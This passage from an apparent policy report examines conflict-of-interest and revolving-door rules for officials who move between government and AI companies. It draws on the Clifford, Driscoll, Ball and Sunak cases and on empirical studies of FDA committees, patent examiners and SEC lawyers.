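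Clifford decided to resign two days later, saying that he did not want the new job to distract from ARIA's work. Stan (2026), in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*, noted that the Guardian had reported that pressure from senior MPs forced him out, while Clifford presented the departure as his own choice.

He agreed to stay until 6 November while the department began looking for a successor. For those two months it set stricter terms:

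- Clifford should stay out of discussions and decisions, including funding decisions, that could influence the wider AI sector in ways that might give Anthropic a disproportionate benefit, even indirectly.
- He should not let information from ARIA be used to Anthropic's advantage, and ARIA should take care over how it shares sensitive material about the company or the AI sector.
- ARIA should agree no partnerships with Anthropic during the period, and Clifford should stay out of any papers or discussions about possible ones.
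- He should not use the chair, or appear to use it, to support Anthropic's interests, fundraising or public profile.
- He should consider whether Anthropic's public positions might conflict with his duties as chair, and raise any concerns early.

ARIA's chief executive had to brief the whole board on the terms, and the agency had to report to the department every fortnight on any use of them. These safeguards are better than a private promise to leave the room. The ban on partnerships is the strongest, because it doesn't depend on anybody spotting a conflict in time. But it also meant ARIA had to forgo any deal with Anthropic in those months, even a good one.

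The first term is much weaker than it looks, because someone has to decide whether a benefit to Anthropic is "disproportionate" and the letter does not name that person. If Clifford decided this himself, he would have had to study the papers he might need to avoid. The last term relies on him even more.

Recusal does nothing about information a person already has. In a hostile commentary, *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI Strategy*, Darling (2026) pointed out that ARIA's chair can see confidential information about British companies that Anthropic might want to buy. Anthropic had bought several start-ups, including a biotech firm for a reported $400 million. A chair who never votes on a start-up's grant may still know what the start-up is worth. The department's answer was a duty of confidentiality, which is sensible but very hard to check.

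McDonald told Onwurah he was confident the mitigations were "a comprehensive framework" for the short transition. That is a narrower claim than saying Clifford could safely have held both posts for years. In his letter, McDonald didn't say whether any conflict would be too big for recusal to resolve, which was the most important question Onwurah had asked. He also didn't include the August assessment, which Byrne had wanted published.

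Judging by the letters, Onwurah has the better case about the original plan. Neither she nor Byrne alleged that Clifford had favoured Anthropic, and the department took the conflict seriously before any MP complained. But the department thought two months of overlap needed tighter terms than those it had set in August, when the arrangement had no announced end. The simpler explanation is that the chair of an agency that does so much AI work could not avoid AI and still do the job properly, though greater publicity may explain some of the difference.

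McDonald also asked officials to review how the newly formed department handles conflicts of interest. He gave no end date for the review and did not promise to publish it.

### One lab out of five

A hypothetical testing body shows why the scope of a recusal matters. It tests models from five labs, with equal work for each, and writes rules that apply to all five. Two of its officials used to work at Lab A. One, a tester, spends four days a week on tests and one day on rules. The other, a rule-writer, does the reverse.

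| What the official must avoid | Tester loses | Rule-writer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of Lab A's models | 0.8 days a week (16%) | 0.2 days a week (4%) |
| Those tests, and every rule that affects Lab A | 1.8 days (36%) | 4.2 days (84%) |
| All of that, and tests of Lab A's rivals | 5 days (100%) | 5 days (100%) |

Both officials lose a fifth of their testing work if they avoid only Lab A's specific-party matters. A colleague can easily cover that work, though the body loses its best-informed examiner of Lab A's models. If the recusal extends to general rules, the rule-writer loses nearly the whole job, because every rule for frontier developers covers Lab A. In that case, the body might as well reassign the rule-writer or require divestment.

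The bottom row could apply to an official who still owns a lot of Lab A's shares, which might rise in value if a rival failed a test. Labs also differ in size, and recusal from a large one could rule out much of a tester's work. If Lab A accounted for 40% of the tests, even the narrowest recusal would take away 1.6 days of the tester's work each week.

By contrast, an official active in any advocacy network could stay out of every matter to which the network is a party and lose almost no work, since such networks submit no models for testing. But this would achieve very little, because the networks care about the rules, and an official who had to stay out of decisions about those would be in the same position as the rule-writer. The same is true of an official whose salary comes from a foundation with a view on licensing.

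### Would excluding people have changed the result?

The best evidence on what recusal achieves comes from the FDA's committees, because their members declare financial ties and vote on the record. Lurie and colleagues studied meetings from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of them, at least one member or voting consultant declared a conflict, yet only 1% of members' appearances ended in recusal. For the 76 meetings with a usable yes-or-no vote on a product, the researchers recounted the votes without the people who had conflicts.

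Excluding the conflicted voters would not have changed the result at any meeting. Lurie's co-authors included staff of Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA over weak disclosure, so they probably hoped for a different finding. Without those voters, support for the drug would have been weaker at 31 meetings, stronger at 8 and the same at 4. But many votes were unanimous, and removing anyone from a unanimous vote in favour automatically shrinks the margin.

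Ackerley and colleagues, consultants hired by the FDA, extended the data to early 2008 and added committees on medical devices and biological products such as vaccines. Excluding voters with conflicts of interest would have changed 7 of 139 results. Most of those changes would have created or broken a tie. Only one vote would have flipped outright, a 9–6 decision that the benefits of a nasal flu vaccine outweighed its risks for certain young children.

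The votes of conflicted members have occasionally decided the outcome. In 2005 a panel considered three COX-2 inhibitors, a type of painkiller. Members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56% for other members. Without the consultants' votes, the panel would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. Lurie and colleagues describe this meeting, but it fell outside the years they studied.

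These recounts cover only the people whom the FDA had allowed to vote, so they cannot show how recused members would have voted. They also remove a person's vote but not the effect of anything the person said before the vote. Lurie and colleagues looked for such an effect and found no link between the share of conflicted members at a meeting and its result, though the sample was small.

The researchers also found that members with ties to a competitor of the drug's maker were about 20% more likely to vote for the drug, apparently against their own interest. Members with ties to the maker showed no clear bias, but the researchers could use only 11 meetings to test this. The FDA took the pattern as evidence that money was not corrupting votes. Lurie and colleagues suggested that any industry tie might indicate a generally favourable attitude to industry. If so, this is close to Kwak's cultural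 capture, and a recusal list organised by company would not cover it.

### Ties to one company and ties to several

Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) found a bias that the earlier studies had been too small to detect reliably. It used records from 1997 to 2011, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings. It separated members with ties only to the company whose product was under review from those who also had ties to its competitors.

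Members tied only to that company had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour, compared with members who had no ties. The odds ratio was 1.16 for members with ties on both sides, which could easily be chance, and 4.97 for members who sat on advisory boards for that company alone. If a member without ties had a 60% chance of voting for the company, these ratios would imply a chance of about 69% for a member tied only to that company and 88% for one who sat on advisory boards for it alone.

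An exclusive tie to a company predicts a favourable vote, and an exclusive advisory role predicts it strongly. This doesn't prove that the money changed anyone's mind, since companies presumably invite scientists who already like their products onto their advisory boards. But the cause matters less than the pattern to someone deciding whom to recuse.

A later review, *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, still found mixed evidence on whether members' conflicts were linked to their votes. The evidence on members of the public who speak at meetings was much more consistent. Those with financial conflicts had between 3 and 6.1 times the odds of giving favourable testimony. An institution that excludes people from votes should therefore also consider whether the people it hears from have conflicts.

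The FDA is less strict about money that reaches a member's organisation. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) covers 234 voting meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group funded by drug companies, and at 11% the group was funded by the company whose drug was under review. The FDA treats such links as an "appearance issue" that does not require recusal. It can waive the concern, and has never published those waivers. An AI agency would have the same gap if it recused former lab staff but ignored advisers whose organisations depended on a lab or a foundation with a stake in the decision.

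### How far the drug evidence applies to AI

The finding about exclusive ties probably carries over best. A senior drug researcher may consult for half a dozen companies, whereas someone who has spent four years at one AI lab typically has most of their wealth and many of their friends there. The sums are also larger. Only 19% of the consulting conflicts that Lurie and colleagues could value exceeded $10,000, and that amount is little more than the value of the shares that the Anthropic engineer with 1,200 restricted stock units receives in one quarter.

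The finding that exclusions rarely change the result is a poor guide for bodies that test AI systems. A typical FDA meeting had nine members and four voting consultants, so one biased vote seldom mattered. At a testing body, two or three people, or even one, may interpret a result. They also decide which tests to run and how to describe an ambiguous answer, and nobody can check their influence on those choices afterwards by recounting votes without them.

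Substitutes are also harder to find in AI. Seven of the 16 drug committees kept their rate of conflicts at or below 20%, which Lurie and colleagues took as a sign that panels largely free of conflicts are possible with enough effort. But medicine has thousands of university specialists, while few people outside the labs have worked on a frontier model.

An agency could respond by pairing examiners from different labs, so that a former OpenAI employee leads on Anthropic's models and a former Anthropic employee leads on OpenAI's. Pham-Kanter's results give some support to this balance, though the study looked at individuals with mixed ties, not teams whose members had different ties. The arrangement would work only for people who had sold their shares. It also wouldn't help with rules that affect every lab, because former employees of competing companies may want the same thing.

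## What may officials do after leaving for an AI company?

An American official who resigns to join an AI company can usually start work there the next day. The main limits bar the former official from pressing certain people in government on the company's behalf. Maskell (2012), in *Post-Employment, “Revolving Door,” Laws for Federal Personnel*, explained to Congress that these laws restrict only certain kinds of representation, apart from narrow rules for procurement officials and bank examiners. In Britain, the European Union and France, an official body can also object to the job itself.

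### The bars in section 207

Section 207 of the federal criminal code bars former officials from contacting or appearing before federal officials, with the intent to influence them, on behalf of someone else, such as a lab, foundation or advocacy group. The ban applies to certain matters or for a certain time. A breach can bring up to a year in prison, or up to five years if it was wilful.

The first restriction on former officials in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* is a permanent ban on lobbying any federal agency or court about specific-party matters, such as contracts or investigations, on which they worked personally and substantially. In practice, the ban lasts as long as the matter does. It applies to everyone who leaves the executive branch, including special government employees.

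For two years after leaving, officials may not argue with the government about matters involving specific parties that were pending under their responsibility during their last year in government, even if they did no work on them. This mainly affects managers. The head of a testing team, for example, could not argue with the government about the team's test of a lab's model, even if they never opened the file.

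Neither bar normally covers rules for a whole industry, because both apply only to matters involving a specific party. Someone who drafted reporting rules for all frontier developers could join one of those developers and, a week later, lobby former colleagues about the same rules.

For one year after leaving, senior officials may not ask their former department for official action on any subject, including general rules and matters they never handled. This ban covers generals, admirals and most political appointees on the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for top officials. It also covers other staff whose basic pay is at least 86.5% of the second-highest rate on that scale, or just under $200,000 a year. Most engineers and policy staff earn less than that in basic pay.

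For two years after leaving office, cabinet secretaries, the vice president and the most senior White House staff may not lobby their old department or anyone in an Executive Schedule post elsewhere in the executive branch.

For the one-year bar, "department" can mean only part of a department. In Federal Register (2008), the Office of Government Ethics agreed to treat the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as separate from the rest of the Commerce Department. CustomsMobile's *Appendix B to Part 2641*, a copy of the regulations from August 2026, still lists NIST separately, along with the bureau that runs export controls. A senior NIST scientist who joins a lab therefore may not lobby NIST for a year but can lobby the export-control bureau immediately. This separation does not apply to people on the Executive Schedule.

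### Rules that start before the official leaves

Procurement is the main area where American law restricts which jobs former officials may take. An official who served as contracting officer or programme manager, or in certain similar roles, on a contract worth more than $10 million cannot take pay from that contractor for a year. The company can still hire them into a division that makes different products.

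A senior examiner who recently led inspections of a bank must wait a year before working for it. Someone who tests a frontier model for the government has much the same relationship with the lab, but no equivalent rule applies to them.

Officials must also generally stay out of matters that would affect a company while they are seeking work there. The regulations, in the July 2026 copy on CustomsMobile, make a small exception for someone who has sent an unsolicited CV and received no encouraging reply, who may still work on general rules that affect the company but not on specific-party matters such as its contracts.

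Once real negotiations begin, section 208, the criminal law on financial conflicts, also applies. Officials who file public financial reports must tell their ethics office about the negotiations within three business days. More junior staff have no such deadline, although a mid-level tester may know far more about a lab's models than the head of the agency does.

### What lapsed in 2025

Several presidents have made their political appointees promise more than section 207 requires. The Congressional Research Service's *Ethics Pledges and Other Executive Branch Appointee Restrictions Since 1993* (2021) traces the practice from Bill Clinton's first day in office to Joe Biden's. The pledges never covered ordinary career staff.

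Biden's version lengthened the one-year bar on senior appointees to two years. It also stopped appointees from working as registered lobbyists to the administration's top officials for two years or until the administration ended, whichever came later. For one year, it banned senior appointees from "shadow lobbying", which means advising lobbyists without contacting officials oneself. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, as The Hill's *Trump axes Biden-era ethics order, lobbying restrictions* (2025) reported.

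In a 2023 campaign video, Trump promised to go further than Biden and ban officials from taking jobs at companies they regulate. *Moving away from his promise, Trump lets “revolving door” restrictions lapse* (Headley, 2026) reports that by February 2026 he had issued no new pledge and the White House would not say whether it planned one. Trump's first-term pledge included a five-year lobbying ban, but he cancelled it as he left office in 2021. Max Stier, who runs the non-profit Partnership for Public Service, told Headley that the administration had "really not treated these ethics restrictions seriously".

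The loss of the ban on shadow lobbying probably matters most for AI policy. A lab already has lobbyists who can get a meeting, so it may gain more from a former official who can tell them what to say.

### An evaluator who joins the lab

Suppose a mid-grade evaluator at a federal testing body spends 2026 testing Lab A's newest model. In January 2027 the evaluator sends Lab A an unsolicited CV. From that day the evaluator must stop testing Lab A's models, but may keep working on a rule for all frontier developers until Lab A shows interest. Lab A makes an offer, and the evaluator starts there on 1 March.

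The evaluator may never contact the government on Lab A's behalf about the 2026 test. The scope of "the 2026 test" is less clear. A retest of the same model after Lab A fixes a fault is probably the same matter, while a test of the next generation is probably a new one. If the evaluator also helped negotiate a standing agreement under which Lab A submits all its models, the permanent bar could cover any later argument about that agreement.

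The two-year bar applies only if the evaluator managed other testers. It then covers, until 1 March 2029, every test that was pending under the evaluator's authority in their final year in government, including tests of rival labs' models. The one-year bar for senior officials doesn't apply at the evaluator's level of pay.

Section 207 does not stop the evaluator from helping Lab A behind the scenes, even on the test that the permanent bar covers. The regulations, as published on CustomsMobile, count a message as a communication only if the former employee intends the government to attribute it to them. The evaluator could therefore draft a letter for a colleague to sign, explain which results worry the agency's managers, and help the colleague rehearse for a meeting. But sitting silently in that meeting would be an offence if the evaluator meant to influence the agency by being there, because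 physical presence counts as an appearance.

The evaluator can also lobby Congress from the first day. The restrictions on former executive-branch staff cover contact with federal agencies and courts, so they don't prevent the evaluator from urging senators to pass or reject a licensing law.

Section 207 also allows former officials to contact their old agency directly if they do so solely to provide scientific or technical information and follow procedures the agency accepts. This is sensible, since the agency may badly need someone to explain how a model works. But in model testing it is hard to separate information from persuasion. An explanation of why an alarming result came from a faulty test could be good science and also serve Lab A's interests.

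Rival labs will worry more about what the evaluator knows. Section 207 limits the use of confidential information only for trade and treaty negotiations. For a year, a former negotiator may not use it to advise anyone about the talks. That would be a useful model for AI testing. Without such a rule, a rival has to rely on confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law, and would find it very hard to prove that the evaluator had told Lab A about the rival's weak points.

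All these limits would still apply if the evaluator joined an advocacy group instead. But a senior official who goes to work for a university can lobby their old department on its behalf immediately, except on matters under the permanent or two-year bars.

Paul Christiano designed and ran tests of leading companies' models at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body. In September 2026, OpenAI appointed him to the board of the non-profit foundation that oversees its business, according to Financial News (2026). Christiano had left CAISI but remained a senior technical adviser at a Commerce Department safety office. He was to stay out of government work related to OpenAI, including evaluations of its models.

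Because Christiano still has a government role, section 208 should also keep him from working on rules for the whole industry. The published summary does not make clear whether his recusal covers such rules.

### Dan Driscoll and Dean Ball

Driscoll stepped down as US Army secretary at the start of September 2026. On 2 November OpenAI announced that he would become its senior counselor for national security modernization. He would work with governments, particularly American allies, and help OpenAI's teams understand what national security institutions need.

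The one-year bar should apply to him, because army secretaries are on the Executive Schedule. Until about September 2027 he may not ask the Army for a decision that OpenAI wants, and at his level the bar probably extends to the whole Defense Department. He may never lobby the government about a specific contract he worked on. For a year he may not represent a foreign government in Washington or advise one on how to influence an American decision. He may still advise an ally on how to use AI, which seems to be much of his new job.

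As secretary, Driscoll pushed the Army to buy commercial software instead of commissioning its own, according to *OpenAI's hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (Rogelberg, 2026). That policy could benefit OpenAI, but it names no company, so the permanent bar doesn't cover it. Under section 207, Driscoll can explain to OpenAI's sales staff how the Army makes such choices. A separate defence law from 2017 may limit him more. It bars the Pentagon's most senior former officers and civilians from lobbying the department for up to two years, and it counts behind-the-scenes work supporting other people's lobbying as lobbying.

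Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, told Rogelberg that OpenAI was hiring significant officials to strengthen its relationship and business with the government. He thought Driscoll's role could raise conflict-of-interest concerns. Driscoll did not answer Fortune's questions, but said in a statement that he wanted to help the United States and its allies use the technology responsibly. Outsiders cannot easily check which contracts he must avoid, because the government does not have to publish the ethics advice it gives to people who leave.

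Section 207 had even less effect on Dean Ball. He spent several months of 2025 as an AI adviser in the White House science office, where, according to his *Biography*, he was the primary staff drafter of America's AI Action Plan, the administration's national strategy. He left that August for think-tank work. In June 2026 OpenAI hired him to lead a new policy team (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*).

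A national strategy is not a specific-party matter, so Ball may discuss the plan with anyone in government on OpenAI's behalf. If he was paid enough for the one-year bar to apply, only about two months of it remained when OpenAI hired him. A pledge like Biden's would have kept him from lobbying the administration's senior officials as a registered lobbyist until January 2029.

Ball's connections have not guaranteed OpenAI a warm welcome. In July 2026 the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, attacked his views on regulation. Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026) suggested the row could complicate the company's relations with the administration. According to SmarterX, an AI education company, when Ball proposed creating regulatory risk for American companies that use Chinese models, David Sacks asked whether he was confessing to a strategy of regulatory capture.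 The Revolving Door Project also published a hostile profile of him. An official who is still on good terms with former colleagues when he leaves may be a greater concern than one who wrote a more important document.

### Britain, the European Union and France

European systems rely more on reviewing the job before the official takes it. Until October 2025, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) did this for British ministers and the most senior civil servants. Critics had long called it toothless, and the government closed it and divided its work between two other bodies.

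| Who is covered | For how long | What the rules restrict | Who enforces them | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: ministers, civil servants and special advisers | Up to two years | New jobs need advice or approval; lobbying the government is usually banned; cabinet ministers normally wait three months | The prime minister's independent adviser for ministers; the Civil Service Commission for top officials; departments for the rest | No criminal penalty; ministers may have to repay severance pay |
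| EU: officials | Two years | The institution can forbid or limit a job related to the last three years' work; senior officials may not lobby it on that work for one year | The official's former institution | Disciplinary action, including pension cuts |
| EU: commissioners | Two years, or three for the president | They must declare new jobs, and may not lobby the Commission on their old portfolio | The Commission, with advice from an ethics committee | The EU's Court of Justice can take away pension rights |
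| France: ministers and officials | Three years | Many private jobs need clearance; joining a company one supervised can be a crime | The High Authority for the Transparency of Public Life, employers and the criminal courts | Up to three years in prison and a fine of €200,000 or more |

The evaluator who tested Lab A would face more scrutiny under any of these systems. At Britain's AI Security Institute, the department could delay the move or attach conditions to it. It would also consider whether the evaluator had seen commercially sensitive information about Lab A's competitors, which section 207 does not cover. At the EU AI Office, the Commission could forbid the job. In France, the evaluator could be prosecuted if the work had included making formal decisions about Lab A or advising on them.

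Cédric O's career shows the limits of the French system, whose written rules look the toughest. O left office as France's digital minister in May 2022. The High Authority let him set up a consulting firm, provided that for three years he did not lobby the ministers he had served with or his former officials. It also stopped him from joining the board of Atos, a large French IT company.

Mistral did not exist when O was a minister, so he could not have supervised it or given it a contract, and the criminal rule on joining such companies did not apply. The lobbying condition covered his French contacts, so it did not stop him from campaigning in Brussels against parts of the EU's AI Act. He also didn't always need to approach the French government, because in September 2023 it appointed him and Mistral's chief executive to a committee that advised it on generative AI.

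The rules for former ministers fit start-ups poorly. They focus on companies a minister has already dealt with, but in a new industry the most valuable contacts may be those a minister brings to a company founded a year later.

As British prime minister, Rishi Sunak set up the body that became the AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, including Anthropic's. He left office on 5 July 2024 and became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments published its advice on both jobs days before it closed. It warned that people could reasonably think the Anthropic post offered the company unfair access and influence.

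ACOBA did not object to either job but set conditions. Sunak was not to use privileged information from his time in office. For two years after leaving office, he was not to advise either company on bids for British government contracts or lobby the government on its behalf. He told the committee that he would not work on British policy for Anthropic, and he said he would give his pay to a charity he and his wife had founded.

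Those two years ended in July 2026, only nine months after Sunak took the jobs. Like Ball, he had been through most of his cooling-off period before he joined an AI company. A cooling-off period that started on the first day of the new job would have restricted both of them for longer, but it would also have penalised people who waited before joining.

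## Do limits on the revolving door change what officials do?

Limits on the revolving door change officials' behaviour, but not always the behaviour that matters most. When Congress restricted lobbying by its former staff, some waited a year before registering as lobbyists, and others kept their pay low enough to avoid the rule. There is much less evidence that cooling-off periods make officials tougher on the companies they might join.

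The fear behind the limits, that people will favour their future employers, is still reasonable. Researchers have found patent examiners and credit analysts who did, although lawyers at the US financial markets regulator who later went into private practice seem to have been tougher than their colleagues.

Nearly all of this research has to deal with selection. If officials were lenient towards an industry they later joined, the hope of a job may have influenced them, or the industry may have hired people who already agreed with it. In the second case, a ban on taking the job would not have changed their decisions.

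### What former colleagues are worth

*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator generated 24% less revenue after that senator left office. The drop was immediate and lasting. These lobbyists still knew how Congress worked but had lost a contact there, so the drop separates the value of contacts from the value of expertise.

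Revenue had not been falling before the departures, and it dropped even when they were unexpected, according to an extract from the working paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010). This is good evidence that clients pay for access. But the researchers measured income, not legislation, so clients may have been paying for meetings that had no effect.

Investors also seem to value former officials. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (2017) found that financial firms' shares rose by an average of 0.6% relative to their industry on the day they announced hiring a former regulator as an executive. The rise does not show whether investors expected the hires to bring expertise or favours.

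*Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2025) traced moves from US agencies into companies. According to a summary in *A Regulator's Career Option* (Charles-Cadogan, 2026), firms became more likely to win government contracts after appointing a recent regulator, and renegotiation later made some of those contracts more expensive. The appointments may not have caused the contracts, however, because a company that plans to bid for more government work has a reason to hire a former official first.

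*How Firms, Bureaucrats, and Ministries Benefit from the Revolving Door* (2026) uses records of the first job that every former civil servant in Japan took after leaving government. It finds that high-ranking officials from the elite economic ministries were more likely than others to join for-profit firms, and that they brought those firms measurable benefits.

### Patent examiners and the firms that hire them

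The US patent office offers an unusually good test of whether officials favour future employers. It sorts applications by technology and assigns them almost at random to examiners in the relevant unit, so an examiner cannot easily pick out a favoured law firm's best applications. Each letter's cover page shows the examiner's name and the firm's address. Supervisors must review junior examiners' decisions but usually approve them with little scrutiny. An examiner with two years' experience made about $75,000 to $104,000 in 2024, while a new patent attorney could make as much as $160,000.

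In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) linked more than a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and the firms that later employed those examiners. About 1,000 of the roughly 10,000 examiners left for law firms, according to the patent firm Boult.

Patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them. The researchers accounted for some examiners being generous to everyone and some firms filing better applications. They ran several more checks because an examiner might have had good reasons to admire a particular firm's work.

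Examiners who later left were also more generous to other firms in the same ZIP code as their future employer, by 6.2% to 11%. This makes sense if they wanted to work in a certain place but did not know which firms would have a vacancy. The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring. Examiners who later left also favoured firms near their old universities, where examiners tended to find work later, but those who stayed at the patent office did not.

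Later patents also cited the favoured patents 21% to 27% less often, which suggests that examiners had let weaker applications through. Selection alone does not easily explain all of these findings.

Tabakovic and Wollmann warn against treating their results as an argument for cooling-off periods. A ban might deter talented people from becoming examiners, and examiners who hope to impress a law firm may work harder. Examiners would also produce the same pattern without an explicit bargain if they merely avoided annoying possible employers.

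### Why tough officials may also get hired

Credit analysts, who judge how likely companies are to repay their debts, sometimes join a company they have rated. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared these analysts' ratings with those of benchmark agencies and found that the analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before they moved, but not other companies' ratings. The comparison accounts for the possibility that the company had become safer, though an analyst may still have been sincerely optimistic about it. According to Tabakovic and Wollmann, the effect was modest, at roughly a tenth of a standard deviation in the ratings.

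In *The Job Rating Game*, Kempf (2019) studied analysts who moved to investment banks. She found a similar bias towards future employers, but these analysts were more accurate overall. ProMarket reported that analysts rarely rated a future employer before moving.

The best-known evidence against the fear that the revolving door makes officials lenient comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) asked whether SEC trial lawyers go easy on the other side to win goodwill or fight hard to show their skill. The published version, *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, covers 336 lawyers and 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007.

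The results mostly supported the second explanation. Lawyers who later joined firms that defended clients against the SEC were more likely to name chief executives as defendants or refer cases for criminal prosecution, according to *SEC's Revolving Door Poses No Great Problem* (Treasury & Risk, 2012). The researchers also found some evidence of favour-seeking.

Selection is a bigger problem in this study than in the patent study because this one compares different lawyers with one another. Able, ambitious lawyers may both win tougher outcomes and get better private offers, whatever their motives. The study also covers only cases that reached court, so it misses any investigation that a lawyer quietly let drop. Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, told The New York Times that former and current SEC staff were in contact long before cases reached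 court.

The two sets of findings are compatible because an official can build a reputation for being tough in general while going easy on the one firm they hope to join. Kempf found roughly this pattern among analysts. According to Charles-Cadogan's review, a 2024 study by Katic and Kim found that firms got better treatment from regulators who later joined them, mostly just before the move. These findings favour rules about specific companies over rules that treat all private work as suspect.

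The evidence from Congress is similarly mixed. Members with staff who later became lobbyists were more productive legislators and gave lobbying firms more access, according to Political Science Now's *Exit Strategy*. These are associations, and they may exist because busy offices attract staff who want to lobby.

Ties from an earlier job can also affect officials' work. SEC staff who review companies' accounts were less likely to flag errors when their former accounting firm had audited the company, as McCombs School of Business' *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight* reported. The findings suggest that professional loyalties may outlast restrictions of one or two years, according to McCombs School of Business' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight*. If so, the one-year limit on American officials' work involving a former employer may be too short. It is also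 too narrow to cover these reviewers' ties, because they had worked for the company's auditor, not the company itself.

### Staying under the pay line

The largest study of a cooling-off rule looks at officials before they leave government. The one-year bar on lobbying one's old agency applies to most career staff only if their basic pay reaches a threshold ($172,400 in 2021). An official who wants the option of lobbying later therefore has a reason to keep their pay just below it.

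In *Closing the Revolving Door*, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023) used payroll records for federal civilian employees from 2004 to 2021. Their figure of 22 million employees counts yearly records, so one person can appear many times. For each of 166 agencies, they estimated how many people would have been in each $1,000 pay band without the rule. They then checked whether there were more people than estimated just below the rule's pay threshold and fewer just above it.

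At 33 agencies, including several financial regulators, significantly more staff than expected earned just below the salary line at which the bar applies. A repeat of the test at an invented line $20,000 lower found an excess at only two agencies. The SEC provided an even better check because most of its staff were exempt from the bar until 2014, and the cluster below the line appeared only after the exemption ended. Staff near the line declined promotions and accepted smaller raises. Those who had stayed just below it were later more likely to leave government and, if they left, to become lobbyists.

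Some officials adjust their pay to avoid the bar. Across the 33 agencies, the response rate averaged 49%, and the marginal person gave up about $6,400 a year. The 49% is based on the number of people missing from the pay range just above the threshold, so it does not mean that half of all staff were planning to leave. Only 4.3% of tracked employees in those agencies were ever within $5,000 below the threshold.

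The exact figures are also not very robust. An earlier draft, summarised in Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door* (2023), found the effect at 13 agencies, with 32% of staff responding.

The researchers express the official's choice as a formula:

Δw / w = λθτ / (r − μ)

The left side is the share of government pay the official will give up to stay below the line. On the right, λ is the yearly chance of a private job offer, θ is the value of the private job relative to the government one, and τ is the share of private earnings the ban would eliminate. The discount rate is r, and μ is yearly wage growth.

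Suppose an official has a 10% yearly chance of an offer, equal pay in both jobs, 27 working years left and a gap of six percentage points between r and μ. If a one-year ban costs the official a year's earnings, they will give up about 6% of their pay to avoid it. For a two-year ban, the figure would be about 12%. When a ban applies only above a pay threshold, lengthening it therefore gives officials more reason to keep their pay below the threshold.

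#### Did the ban make SEC lawyers tougher?

Kalmenovitz and colleagues also used the end of the SEC's exemption to test for leniency. They compared enforcement attorneys whose pay was within $5,000 of the threshold from 2010 to 2017. After the exemption ended, attorneys just above the threshold became 35 percentage points more likely to file a case in a given year, relative to attorneys just below it in the same office. That difference is slightly larger than the average filing rate. The researchers conclude that people with worse job prospects in the private sector enforce the law more vigorously.

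Selection may explain much of this result. Attorneys could choose whether to be above or below the cutoff, and the share below it rose from 64% to 94% after the reform. The few who stayed above it may never have wanted to leave government, so the ban might have sorted attorneys by their career plans without making any of them tougher.

The simplest comparison adds to this doubt, because attorneys below the line became 40 percentage points less likely to file a case, while those above it hardly changed. One possible reason is that many more attorneys below the line were now competing for the same cases. The researchers adjust for this in their main estimates and the gap remains, but it is still unclear whether the ban increased enforcement overall.

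They also report that the 33 agencies had about 15% fewer regulations than other agencies. That comparison is weaker still, because agencies differ in many ways besides their staff's job prospects.

Finally, the researchers built a model to estimate what other policies would do. The table gives the average change across the agencies where staff responded to the line.

| Policy | Leniency | People willing to work in government | Pay given up to stay below the line |
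|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the ban to two years | −0.5% | −0.13% | Roughly doubles |
| Abolish the ban | +1.7% | +0.18% | Falls to zero |
| Double the cost of being lenient, through closer monitoring | −50.2% | −4.1% | Halves |

The researchers conclude that monitoring works much better, because officials can avoid a pay-based rule by staying below its threshold but can't avoid a watchdog that way. The reasoning is sensible, but the size of the difference comes mostly from the model's assumptions. In the model, the cost of leniency rises with the square of leniency, while the benefit rises roughly in a straight line. Under those assumptions, doubling the cost must cut leniency by about half at every agency. The figures do not show that an actual inspector general could achieve anything similar.

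### Hiring a colleague, or waiting out the year

The Honest Leadership and Open Government Act of 2007 barred congressional staff who earned at least 75% of a member's salary from lobbying their former employers in Congress for a year. In *Congressional Staff and the Revolving Door* (2014), Drutman and Cain compared covered and uncovered staff before and after the law. After it passed, covered staff were less likely to become lobbyists within a year, especially in the Senate, which had adopted much tougher limits on contact.

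The comparison gives a reasonable estimate of the law's effect on job choice if staff did not move across the pay threshold. The law's effect on influence is less clear, because demand for senior Senate committee staff not covered by the rule rose after the reform. A client who could not hire the staff director could hire the deputy, who knew many of the same people.

Many covered staff also waited out the ban. According to the draft abstract on Election Law Blog, the law had a measurable effect on registration in the first year but a much smaller effect on whether people ever became lobbyists. A one-year ban is only meant to delay lobbying, and whether the delay helps depends on how quickly contacts lose their value.

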